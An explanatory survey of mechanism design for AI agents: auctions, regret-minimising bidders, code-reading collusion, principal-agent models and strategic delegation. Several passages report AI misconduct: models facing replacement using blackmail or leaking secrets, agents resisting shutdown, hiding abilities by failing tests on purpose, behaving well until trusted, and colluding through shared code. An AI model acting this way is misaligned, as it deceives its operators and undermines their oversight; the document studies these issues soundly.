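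It also lets losing bidders collude. If a single licence is worth only $0.5 billion to each small bidder, the large bidder should win. But if the small bidders each bid $2 billion, they win and again pay nothing. Neither this collusion nor the revenue problem occurs when all bidders treat the goods as substitutes. A single bidder who needs the whole package is enough to bring both problems back if the other bidders have suitable values.

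Winners can still collude when the goods are substitutes. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, two bidders prefer different goods, and each values its favourite at 10, the other good at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite, pays 8 and gains 2. If each claims to want only its favourite, each pays nothing and gains 10.

### The price of protection against false names

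The simplest protection is to sell the slots only as a pair. VCG then becomes Vickrey's auction for one object, in which a second name can only raise the price its owner pays. But if firm 2 valued one slot at 6 and a third firm valued one at 7, selling the pair to firm 1 would produce a value of 10 instead of 13. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a less drastic rule, the LDS protocol. It keeps honest bidding optimal and did better in simulations than always selling one bundle, but it does not guarantee the highest total value. *A robust open ascending-price multi-unit auction protocol against false-name bids* (2005) presents an auction for several units that came close to full efficiency in simulations. Its guarantee is weaker because sincere bidding is only an equilibrium, which means a bidder has to trust that the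 others are sincere too.

Another approach is to find out who is behind each bid. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to do this. A platform can require users to log in, but anyone it bans can open another account. A proof-of-personhood system, such as the World Foundation's iris scans, gives each human one identity, but it needs mass adoption to work well. Neither stops a firm from bidding through subsidiaries or employees.

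Sellers can also place false bids to push up the price. A descending-price (Dutch) auction makes this pointless, because the first bid ends the sale and a false one would leave the seller with its own object. But bidders then lose their dominant strategy and have to guess how long they can safely wait.

### Agents that learn from repeated auctions

Many bidding agents record how well each possible bid would have done and favour the best ones, rather than calculating an equilibrium. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. An agent minimises regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, chooses bids at random in proportion to their weights and, after each round, shifts weight towards the bids that would have earned the most. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing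 Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) cites evidence that bidding in large online advertising auctions is consistent with this kind of learning.

Kolumbus and Nisan showed that an operator can do better by misreporting its value to a faithful learning agent, even in repeated second-price auctions, where honest bidding is a dominant strategy. In their main example, agent 1 has a value of 1 and agent 2 a value of 0.5. Agent 1 soon learns to bid above 0.5 and always wins. From then on, every bid available to agent 2 earns it zero, so it has nothing more to learn, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5. Agent 1 therefore pays about 0.27 on average, well below the 0.5 that the theory predicts.

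Now suppose the first operator's true value is only 0.4. If it reports this honestly, its agent always loses. If it reports 1, its agent wins every auction after the initial phase at an average price of about 0.27, so the operator gains roughly 0.13 per auction. The object then goes to the operator who values it less. The second operator can exaggerate too, and the resulting game between operators has many equilibria, with no natural way to choose among them.

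In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, operators by contrast have no reason to deceive their own agents. The agent with the lower value has to bid close to that value to have any chance, and the other learns to bid just above it. The winner therefore pays about the second-highest value, as in a truthful second-price auction. The proof covers two agents that rarely choose bids with a poor past record, and it assumes that the distribution of their bids converges. Other regret-minimising agents can reach worse outcomes for the seller. For example, two agents with values of 1 could cycle together through bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. The average price would be about 0.46, yet neither agent could have earned more by always making the same bid.

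Switching to first-price auctions is therefore only a partial fix. It removes the dominant strategy for bidders who do reason about the auction, and it does not work in every market. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a pay-your-bid auction for two advertising slots, one with half as many clicks as the other. When two equal operators reported their values honestly, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium of the operators' game, one operator exaggerated its value and the other somewhat understated its own, and the auctioneer's share fell to 11%. According to earlier work they cite, a long initial phase of random bidding does restore truthful bidding in second-price auctions, but operators have to pay for the random bids.

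Operators do not always benefit from deceiving their agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms that compete in quantities, with a market price of 1 minus total output and a cost of 1/2 per unit. If both tell their agents the true cost, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. But if both firms misreport, they end up reporting 2/5 and earning 1/50 each, 28% less than with honest reports. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

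### Sellers that know how a buyer learns

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller can profit from knowing only the general type of algorithm a buyer uses. In the paper's example, a buyer values an item at 25 cents in half of all rounds, at 50 cents in a quarter and at $1 in a quarter. The most a seller can earn from a rational buyer in a single round is 25 cents on average, by posting a fixed price. Over 1,200 rounds, that comes to $300.

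Suppose instead that the buyer's agent almost always chooses the bid with the best total record so far, and keeps a separate record for each value. Braverman and colleagues call such algorithms mean-based, and multiplicative weights is one of them. The seller accepts only bids of $1, gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges $1 for the last 600. The agent's behaviour then depends on its value in each round:

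- At a value of $1, it always buys.
- At 50 cents, the record of the $1 bid improves by 50 cents a round and then worsens by 50 cents a round, so the agent keeps buying until the end.
- At 25 cents, the record worsens three times as fast as it improved, so the agent stops buying after round 800.

The seller collects $1 in each of 200 rounds and in about half of the remaining 400, for a total of about $400. By offering more options, the seller can get arbitrarily close to $600, the full value of the items to the buyer, without knowing how likely each value is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several competing buyers, so competition among buyers does not rule out such a scheme.

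An agent that never bids above its value is less exposed, but in this example the seller can still earn $350 from it with a different auction. Braverman and colleagues found a better learning algorithm that fixes the problem completely. It also compares the agent's earnings at each value with what the agent would have earned by behaving as it does at lower values. When its value is 50 cents, the agent would calculate that it would have earned more by stopping at round 800, as it does when its value is 25 cents. Against this algorithm, the seller cannot earn more in the long run than by charging the fixed price.

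The algorithm needs more comparisons, and its potential losses while learning grow with the number of possible values. The operator also has to know which algorithm its agent runs. That can be difficult in online advertising, where the auction platform often supplies the bidding agent too. None of these results applies directly to a language model that bids from a written history, because nobody has shown that it minimises regret or is mean-based.

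### Limits on computation

VCG requires the allocation with the highest total value. Finding it can take too long in large auctions for packages of goods, so a programmer may use an approximation, and honest bidding may then no longer be optimal. Suppose firm 1 values the pair of slots at 10, while firms 2 and 3 want one slot each, worth 6 and 7. The program accepts the highest bid first and then any others that still fit. If every firm bids honestly, firm 1 wins the pair. If firm 3 instead bids 11, it wins one slot and firm 2 gets the other. The VCG formula, calculated with the same program, charges firm 3 10 − 6 = 4 for a slot it values at 7, so lying earns it 3.

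Changing the payments can fix this. If everyone knows which package each bidder wants, the program can charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. To win, Firm 3 would then have to pay 10 for a slot worth 7, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Firm 1 wins and pays 7, but the total value is still only 10, while an exact calculation would achieve 13.

In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen gave the name algorithmic mechanism design to the search for rules that are both incentive compatible and quick to compute. Their main example was dividing tasks among machines so that the last task finishes as early as possible, when only each machine's owner knows its speed. VCG instead minimises total working time. If one machine needs 1 hour for each of ten tasks and another needs 1.1 hours, VCG gives all ten to the faster machine, which takes 10 hours, while an even split would take 5.5.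 Nisan and Ronen proved that no incentive-compatible rule without randomness can guarantee a finishing time of less than twice the shortest possible.

Reporting a type can be too expensive. A bidder for 20 different slots would have to value 1,048,575 packages. If each valuation took one cent of computing time, a complete report would cost about $10,500. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that the revelation principle fails when such costs count, because participants may prefer a mechanism that requires less of them. Questioning bidders over several rounds can greatly reduce the burden, but their answers may reveal information that rivals can use in later rounds.

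Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm made a further criticism of the revelation principle in 2004. They constructed cases in which the best truthful mechanism leaves the designer with a problem that no known method solves quickly. A mechanism that does not rely on truthful reports can pass this problem to a participant. If the participant solves it, the designer does as well as under the truthful mechanism, and otherwise does better. A designer who considers only truthful mechanisms would miss this advantage, although it may disappear once participants use more capable agents.

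Restrictions on what participants can report create another computational problem. For example, if a platform tests agents so that they cannot claim abilities they lack, the revelation principle can fail. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism in such cases is NP-hard, even with only two possible outcomes and participants who all have the same preferences, so a fast general method probably does not exist.

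### Programs that read each other

The two firms in the pricing example needed repeated play to sustain the cartel price of 6. They could sustain it in a single period with the code-reading programs that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. Suppose each firm submits a program that charges 6 if the rival's program is identical to it and 4 otherwise. Both earn 36. A firm that submits any other program faces a price of 4 and earns at most 32, so neither wants to change. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved a result similar to the folk theorem. If the programs instead charge nothing when the rival's program differs, a firm that switches can earn no more than 18.

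The same method can make collusion in a VCG auction stable. When the two bidders with favourite goods each hide their interest in the other good, each lowers only the other's payment, so an informal agreement between them is weak. If their agents can read each other's code, each can be written to hide its interest only if the other's code does the same. An operator's gain would then fall from 10 to 2 if it switched to an honest agent.

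Comparing code word for word is fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the rival's program would respond to it and copies that response. The small probability ensures the chain of simulations eventually ends, but long chains take computing time. All such programs also require proof that the displayed code is the code that runs. Even that proof would help little for a language model, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour by reading its billions of numerical parameters.

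A marketplace can prevent this kind of collusion by keeping agents' code private, but this also prevents useful commitments, such as a promise to complete a deal only if the other side will. It could instead restrict which agents may enter. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with invented payoffs for two operators who choose bargaining agents. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, one adds a tool that looks up market prices, and each earns 3.90. Both would earn more with stronger models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23). If the marketplace bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the operator that loses the tool earns slightly less, 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that such bans can also hold back useful tools and encourage evasion.

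### When taking part costs almost nothing

The theorems usually ignore the time and effort it takes to send and read messages. In practice, people send fewer job applications and offers because each one takes effort to write. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to remove much of this effort and cause congestion. Suppose an application with little chance of success is worth 50 cents to the applicant and nothing to the employer, who spends $2 reading it. If an agent can write it for 1 cent, the applicant gains 49 cents by sending it, but the applicant and employer together lose about $1.50.

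A fee of $2 would prevent this waste. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms may charge for posts, and they point to Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and now lets site owners charge AI agents for access. But fees also keep out people who have good reasons to apply but little money. The appropriate fee is lower if employers use software to read applications. Even then, a carefully written application no longer shows that the applicant is interested, as it once did, because it takes no effort to write.

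Bargaining also changes when taking part requires little time or effort. Many bargaining models assume that people settle because they lose time by delaying. An agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and start long before its operator needs an agreement. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027. A model of how two impatient people divide a gain may therefore be of little use for predicting how two agents divide it when both can wait.

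Shahidi and colleagues doubt that agents that compare every offer will push prices down to cost, because many economists made a similar prediction about the internet and price differences persisted. Sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare, and agents that match buyers more closely to particular products may make those buyers less willing to switch. Platforms could require prices in a standard machine-readable format, but this would also help sellers' agents detect a rival's price cut, making a cartel easier to enforce.

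## When the agent's objective is not the operator's

The auction theorems assume that the party choosing the bid also pays the price. When an AI agent bids, its operator pays, so the price restrains the agent's bidding only if the agent cares about the operator's money.

Suppose an operator values a good at 10, but its agent behaves as if the good were worth 14, perhaps because its training rewarded it for winning. In a second-price auction, the agent's dominant strategy is to bid 14. A rival firm bids its true value of 12. The agent wins and the operator pays 12, gaining 2 by the agent's objective but losing 2 by the operator's own valuation. The operator also gets the good even though the rival values it more. Anyone who saw only the bids would conclude that the auction had worked, because every bidder did what was best by its own objective.

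The bias changes the result only if the rival bids between 10 and 14. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 20, an aligned agent earns its operator 2.50 per auction on average, and the biased agent earns 2.10. Halving the bias would cut the loss from 0.40 to 0.10, so small biases do little harm in second-price auctions. The operator could also forbid bids above 10, which would prevent this overbidding whatever the agent's objective. But the operator would have to know what the good is worth, and operators often delegate bidding because the agent is better able to find out.

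### The principal-agent model

Economists study delegation with the principal-agent model, in which a principal gives a task to an agent with different interests and better information. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does. With hidden information, or adverse selection, the principal cannot see the agent's type, such as how capable it is.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who cannot tell whether a miner is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and any other find is worth $500. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner makes $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's average profit to $1,433.

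Hard work increases the miner's average bonus by $33, so the effort must cost him that much. But he collects $67 on average, since even a miner who shirks sometimes earns the bonus by luck. The other $33 is an agency rent, the surplus a principal has to leave to an agent whose effort it cannot observe. An owner who could see the effort would pay $33 for it and make $1,467.

The bonus works because the miner wants money. An operator can similarly reward a pricing agent that is still learning by trial and error, because the reward in its program determines what it learns. For a language model that has finished training, a promised bonus is only more text in its instructions. Designing a mechanism that rewards the agent itself therefore requires knowing what the agent values.

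### Rewards that leave something out

Rewarding results can backfire when the principal can measure only some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it may then be better to weaken the reward for the measurable tasks (discussed in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, 2019). Suppose an online shop's agent has 10 hours of computing time a day to divide between making sales and checking the advice it gives customers. Each task is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, but the operator can measure only sales. An even split is worth 44.7 to the operator. If the reward depends on sales alone, the agent spends all 10 hours selling, which is worth 31.6.

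An operator with a human assistant might do better to pay a flat wage and ask for an even split between the two tasks, because many people will make a reasonable effort at both without a bonus. An agent that has learned only to increase sales will not work at both by default.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI agent's actions, resembles an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, run out of time, or want something that no known technique can teach. People may also leave gaps in either one on purpose and plan to fill them once they know more.

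People cope with these gaps better than machines do. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays per box will walk around the vase, although the contract does not mention vases either. Law and custom in effect add terms to the contract, because the worker knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reference or guilt.

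Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need the same outside support. An agent would have to predict which actions the community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. Language models have made the prediction easier since 2019, because they have learned from large amounts of text about what people approve of. Getting an agent to act on the prediction is harder. An agent can correctly predict that customers would object to a hidden fee and still charge it if its objective gives their objections no weight.

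The economics of contracts also suggests a way to detect misalignment. If human intervention hinders a misaligned agent more than an aligned one, an agent's willingness to ask for human input could serve as a signal of its alignment, much as a degree can signal ability when studying is harder for less able people. The signal would fail if a misaligned agent could choose to ask only about decisions that do not affect its objective.

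### Does the theory fit AI agents?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what the principal-agent literature implies for AI risk. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson objected that this would require enormous agency rents, while economists' models usually find modest ones. Christiano replied that his scenario needed only ordinary rents. People might become richer in absolute terms and still lose influence over the future to AI systems that had collected those rents. If conflict followed, people could end up worse off. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can extract while doing its task, so they cannot show what it will later do with those gains.

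Modest rents in the models are also weak evidence about accidents, because nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett pointed out that it is easy to write a model without that assumption. A principal that rewards lower carbon dioxide levels and thinks only of carbon capture may be rewarding a chemical reaction that indirectly kills everyone. Economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from assuming that the principal doesn't know every action. They also rarely study principals who are less rational than their agents, because the principal in most of their applications is a sophisticated firm.

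Another objection is that the models assume somebody can enforce the contract, which may be impossible against a very capable AI system. One reply is that people would stop using agents they could not hold to an agreement. This reply is plausible for a pricing agent that visibly loses money, but less so for an agent whose failures take years to appear.

For AI firms, the size of ordinary agency rents matters more than these extreme cases. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and fall when agents compete for the work. Software is easy to copy, so an operator can choose among many agents, but having that choice offers little protection if they are all copies of one model.

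Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems will work on AI agents:

- **Incentives.** Bonuses and fines rely on self-interest, which AI agents may lack. Programming an agent to care about its own money would create the very conflict of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Many failures also come from incompetence, which no bonus can fix.
- **Monitoring.** AI agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and it can be hard to judge business decisions even afterwards. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways.
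- **Enforcement.** Fines, prison and disgrace may mean nothing to software. Shutting an agent down can be expensive if a business depends on it, and an agent may resist.

Kolt also notes that AI agents have some advantages over human agents. Software can log everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on employees. An operator could, for example, give 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent the same offer with and without a kickback.

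Rauba and colleagues defend the principal-agent view, arguing that it fits whenever an agent has private information and a conflicting goal, including when the principal is itself a language model that assigns work to others. An agent has private information because it has read documents its supervisor has not, and because nobody can reliably interpret its internal calculations. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulations in which models facing replacement used blackmail or leaked secrets. Safety researchers distinguish between agents that work against their principal now and agents that behave well until they have gained trust. Rauba and colleagues regard the first as hidden action and the second as hidden type.

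They answer three objections. The first is that language models are not rational. They reply that developers train these models to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality suits them better than it suits people. The second is that better technology will make agents transparent. They reply that full monitoring would remove much of the reason to delegate. The third is doubt that workable mechanisms exist. They reply that designers can restrict what agents are able to do or reward them for doing the right thing.

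The second reply is the strongest because it does not depend on how well researchers come to understand language models. The first is weaker because training an agent to optimise an objective does not guarantee that its later behaviour serves that objective. The third answers Kolt only in part. Restrictions work on any agent that cannot evade them, but a reward must still be something the agent values, and Rauba and colleagues leave the design of such rewards to future research.

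LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, instead attributes the conflict to the fact that nobody can specify an AI agent's objective completely. In this account, human agents bring their own values to a job, while an AI agent has only the objective that people programmed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models acquire goals of their own, but an operator faces a similar problem in either case. LaCroix adds that an agent may answer to several principals at once, such as its developer, its user and the people its decisions affect, which the two-party model leaves out. An advertiser whose bidding agent comes from the auction platform is in this position, since the platform gains when the agent bids too much.

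### When a different objective pays

In the cases discussed so far, an agent with the wrong objective has only cost its operator money. But an operator may deliberately choose such an agent to change how rivals behave. Economists call this strategic delegation.

*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) uses a monopolist facing a possible entrant to illustrate how an operator can gain from an agent whose objective differs from its own. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market and 1 in a price war, while the entrant earns 3 if the two share the market and loses 1 in a price war. If the monopolist maximises profit, it will share the market after entry, so the entrant comes in and the monopolist earns 4. If the monopolist instead hands control to an agent that will fight a price war rather than give up market share, and the entrant knows this, the entrant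 stays out and the monopolist earns 10.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies competing firms whose owners first choose how to pay their managers and then let them set prices or quantities. Each manager maximises a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue, which amounts to revenue minus a multiple of costs. The weight therefore determines whether the manager acts as if costs were higher or lower than they are. The earlier two-firm pricing example has no costs, but an operator can get the same effect by telling its agent to treat each sale as costing a notional amount c.

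The agent's best reply to a rival price of r is 3 + r/4 + c/2. If the rival's agent is aligned, the operator's price settles at 4 + 8c/15 and the rival's at 4 + 2c/15. The operator earns the most when it sets a notional cost of about 0.54. Its price is then 4.29 and its rival's is 4.07, and it earns 32.14 instead of 32. The rival gains more, earning 33.15, because it raises its price less and wins some of the operator's customers. If each operator chooses the notional cost that is best for itself, both set it at about 0.55. Both prices then rise to 4.36 and both profits to 33.32, at the buyers' expense.

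When firms compete in quantities, the operator's best distortion is to make its agent eager to sell, for example with a notional bonus of 0.64 per unit. The rival then expects the firm to produce more and produces less itself, which benefits the firm. In price competition, the operator instead makes its agent reluctant to sell, because the firm gains when its rival charges more, and the rival does so if it expects the firm to charge more.

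| Competition in | Neither delegates strategically | One does (its profit, rival's profit) | Both do | Price if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 32 each | 32.14, 33.15 | 33.32 each | 4.36 (up from 4) |
| Quantities | 34.56 each | 34.71, 33.34 | 33.51 each | 4.42 (down from 4.80) |

In quantity competition, the operators face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by making its agent more aggressive, but both lose if both do so. The operators in Kolumbus and Nisan's quantity game faced the same dilemma, and Fershtman and Judd's formula gives the false cost of 2/5 that both ended up reporting.

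Strategic delegation works only if it changes what the rival does, so the rival must know about it. If the rival wrongly believes the operator's agent is aligned, the rival charges 4. The agent with a notional cost of 0.54 then charges 4.27 and earns 31.86, less than an aligned agent would. The rival must also believe that the operator will not secretly switch agents, because once the rival has raised its price to 4.07, the operator could increase its earnings from 32.14 to 32.29 by switching to an aligned agent.

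Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's real incentives through repeated play. A rival does not need to know the operator's instructions if its agent adjusts to the prices it observes. But both processes take time, and they also let the rival's agent respond if the operator later changes those instructions.

A price of 4.36 gives a price index of 0.18, although neither firm would punish a price cut and each agent is playing its best reply under its own objective. A researcher who assumes that both agents maximise profit could therefore mistake strategic delegation for weak collusion.

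Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found that the contrast between prices and quantities disappears if operators can also include the rival's profit in their agents' objectives. In the two-firm market, operators who compete in prices would tell their agents to count a third of the rival's profit as a gain, and operators who compete in quantities would tell them to count a fifth of it as a loss. In both cases, the price is 4.50 and each firm earns 33.75. An operator can easily add such an instruction to an agent's prompt. But Fershtman and Judd warned that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it makes collusion easier.

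Evidence that firms delegate in this way is limited. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested a similar model on executive pay and could not confirm its predictions. The model may fit operators of AI agents better, because they can change an agent's objective more easily than a company can renegotiate an executive's contract. Data on executive pay cannot show whether it does.

### Whether competition removes misaligned agents

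Economists commonly justify assuming that firms maximise profit by arguing that firms that don't will fail. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms by the profits they make, whatever their motives, and Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend models of profit-maximising firms. If the argument holds for AI firms, researchers can largely ignore misaligned agents, because operators will either replace them or go bankrupt.

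Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that the argument can fail when firms are large enough to affect each other's profits. Suppose one agent in the two-firm market overvalues each sale by 1.50, and the other is aligned. The biased agent charges 3.20 and earns 30.08. The aligned agent responds with a price of 3.80 and earns 28.88. Each earns less than the 32 it would earn if both were aligned, but the biased agent earns more than its rival because its bias reduces the rival's profit more than its own.

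Whether the bias spreads depends on whom operators compare themselves with. If the less profitable firm copies its rival's agent, the bias spreads, and both firms end up charging 3 and earning 27. An agent that maximised the difference between the two firms' profits would also charge 3. But if there are many separate two-firm markets and operators copy whichever type of agent earns most on average across all of them, the bias dies out. This is because an aligned agent earns more than a biased one against both an aligned rival (32 instead of 30.08) and a biased rival (28.88 instead of 27).

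Across many markets, however, the aligned agent would lose out to the agent that treats each sale as costing 0.54. Against an aligned rival, that agent earns 32.14, while an aligned agent would earn 32. Against a copy of itself, it earns 33.30, while an aligned agent would earn 33.15. Within a single market, though, it earns less than its aligned rival, so neither selection across markets nor selection within one reliably favours alignment. Alchian's and Friedman's argument is stronger in markets with many small firms, where no firm can gain an advantage by hurting the others.

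Selection can also be slow. In the second-price auction, the agent that overvalued the good by 4 lost its operator 0.40 per auction on average, but its earnings varied much more than that between auctions. An operator that compared only earnings would need around 600 auctions with each agent to distinguish the bias from bad luck. The operator could find the bias much sooner by estimating the good's value itself and comparing the agent's bids with those estimates.

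### Delegation games

A market of AI firms can do badly because agents disobey their operators or because obedient agents work against each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes the first problem, a failure of control, from the second, a failure of cooperation. Its model consists of two games with the same strategies but separate payoffs. The agents choose strategies according to the payoffs in the first game, and the payoffs in the second are what each outcome is worth to the operators.

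In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coastal road. Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. But the first passenger likes the coast, and if the first car took the coastal road, the passengers would get 4 and 6. The lower payoffs are a failure of control, which cars that shared their passengers' preferences could avoid.

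The pricing example, with prices limited to 4 and 6, is a failure of cooperation. Both agents serve their operators perfectly, but each operator earns 32 instead of 36.

Either kind of failure can come from what the agents want or from what they can do, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it compares | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its operator's | The preferences are identical |
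| Individual capability | An agent's payoff with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | The agent plays a best reply |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the welfare of all agents | All agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability | The agents' average payoff with that in the worst equilibrium and the best outcome | The agents do as well together as their individual capabilities allow |

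To calculate individual alignment, one subtracts the average from each set of payoffs, rescales both sets to the same size and measures the distance between them. The score is 1 minus half that distance, so exactly opposite preferences score 0. In the pricing example, an agent whose only objective is units sold scores about 0.71. It would charge 4 whatever its rival did, as an aligned agent would, so its misalignment costs the operator nothing in this market.

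Collective alignment in the pricing example is about 0.04, because most of what a firm gains by undercutting its rival comes from that rival. For agents that make no mistakes, collective capability equals the outcome index measured by profits, which is 0 if both firms charge 4 and 1 if both charge 6.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with a single equilibrium, operators lose almost everything they could have gained, even though their agents are perfectly aligned and capable. This can happen even if the agents' preferences are almost identical. Small mistakes can also add up to very large losses when several agents respond to each other.

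Their main theorem limits how far the operators' average payoff can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × [loss from mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × (best outcome − worst equilibrium)] + remainder.

The misalignment term gives more weight to operators with more at stake, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the operators' units. In the pricing example, the agents are aligned and make no mistakes, so the limit is (1 − 0) × (36 − 32) = 4, which is exactly what the operators lose.

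The remainder arises when each agent is aligned with its own operator but the agents together give the operators' interests the wrong weights. Suppose two agents have to decide whose delivery goes first. Going first is worth 100 to one operator and 10 to the other, but each agent treats it as worth 1 to its own operator. Each agent has the same preferences as its operator, but because the stakes appear equal, the agents might toss a coin. The average total value is then 55, instead of the 100 from always letting the first operator's delivery go first. The remainder disappears if the agents' payoffs reflect the operators' stakes in the right proportions.

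Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games in which they varied one measure and held the others at 0.9. The operators' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in small games, where coordination is easy. In larger games, actual losses were often well below the theorem's limit, which made the limit less informative.

Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data than capability. A researcher can estimate it by comparing the payoffs of agents and operators across a sample of outcomes, whether or not the agents would choose those outcomes. Measuring capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved instead, so the researcher has to observe them acting both alone and together. For real agents, even estimating alignment is difficult, because the researcher needs to know the agents' payoffs.

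The model leaves out strategic delegation, because operators do not choose their agents in response to each other. The agent with a notional cost of 0.54 has an alignment score below 1, yet it earns its operator more than an aligned agent would. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds how badly operators can do but does not imply that they always do worse with less aligned agents.

The model also counts only the operators' welfare. Two sellers whose agents settle on the cartel price have a collective capability of 1, although buyers pay 6 instead of 4. If the model counted buyers' welfare too, the price increase would reduce total welfare.

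## Mechanisms for agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown

Before deploying an AI agent, an operator often doesn't know the agent's preferences or everything it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what rules an operator can usefully set in that position.

An agent's type here consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the information it will receive before it acts, whereas a bidder in a simple auction has only its value to report. The mechanism takes a report from the agent, recommends a plan for each piece of information the agent might receive, and assigns a reward to every action. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition. The agent then receives its information, chooses any action it can take, and gets its own payoff plus the reward. The report can be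 a statement, a test score, or a record from a trial period, as long as the operator's rules depend on it.

Because the agent chooses its own actions, the mechanism must deter lying and disobedience in combination as well as separately. A purchasing agent may gain by understating its abilities and then disobeying the plan it is given, even if it would gain nothing by understating them and following the plan for a weaker agent, or by reporting honestly and then disobeying.

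### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

An agent that knows German can fail a German test on purpose, but one that knows no German cannot pass it. More capable agents can therefore imitate less capable ones, but not the reverse.

Under restrictions of this kind, the revelation principle can fail. Suppose agents have skill levels 1, 2 and 3 and all want access to a customer database, but the operator wants to admit only levels 1 and 2. Level 3 can pass for level 2, and level 2 for level 1, but level 3 cannot pass for level 1. If the operator admits agents that report level 2, level 3 will claim to be level 2. The operator can get the outcome it wants only by admitting just the agents that report level 1, because level 2 will then lie to get in and level 3 cannot.

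Bergemann and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if level 3 can pass for level 2, and level 2 for level 1, then level 3 can pass for level 1. This is reasonable when the evidence consists of certificates that an agent can withhold but not forge, though it is less so if an expert cannot convincingly reproduce a beginner's mistakes. Under this assumption, the revelation principle holds again. For any equilibrium of any mechanism with one round of communication, there is a mechanism with the same outcome in which every type reports honestly, receives a plan it can carry out, and follows it.

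### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Suppose a purchasing agent learns whether demand will be high or low. Its operator wants a large order when demand is high and a small one when it is low, but the agent always prefers a large order, by 6 when demand is high and by 4 when it is low. A reward of 5 for small orders makes the agent do what the operator wants. If the two values were swapped, no reward would work, because any reward large enough to produce small orders when demand is low would also produce them when demand is high.

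We can tell these cases apart without searching for a reward. Suppose the agent swaps its two actions, ordering little when demand is high and a lot when it is low. The swap leaves it worse off in the first case, where it loses 6 and gains 4, but better off in the second, where it loses 4 and gains 6. The rewards cancel out of the total because the agent takes each action once either way. With more than two possible pieces of information, the agent must not gain in total from passing the actions around any cycle, a condition economists call cyclical monotonicity.

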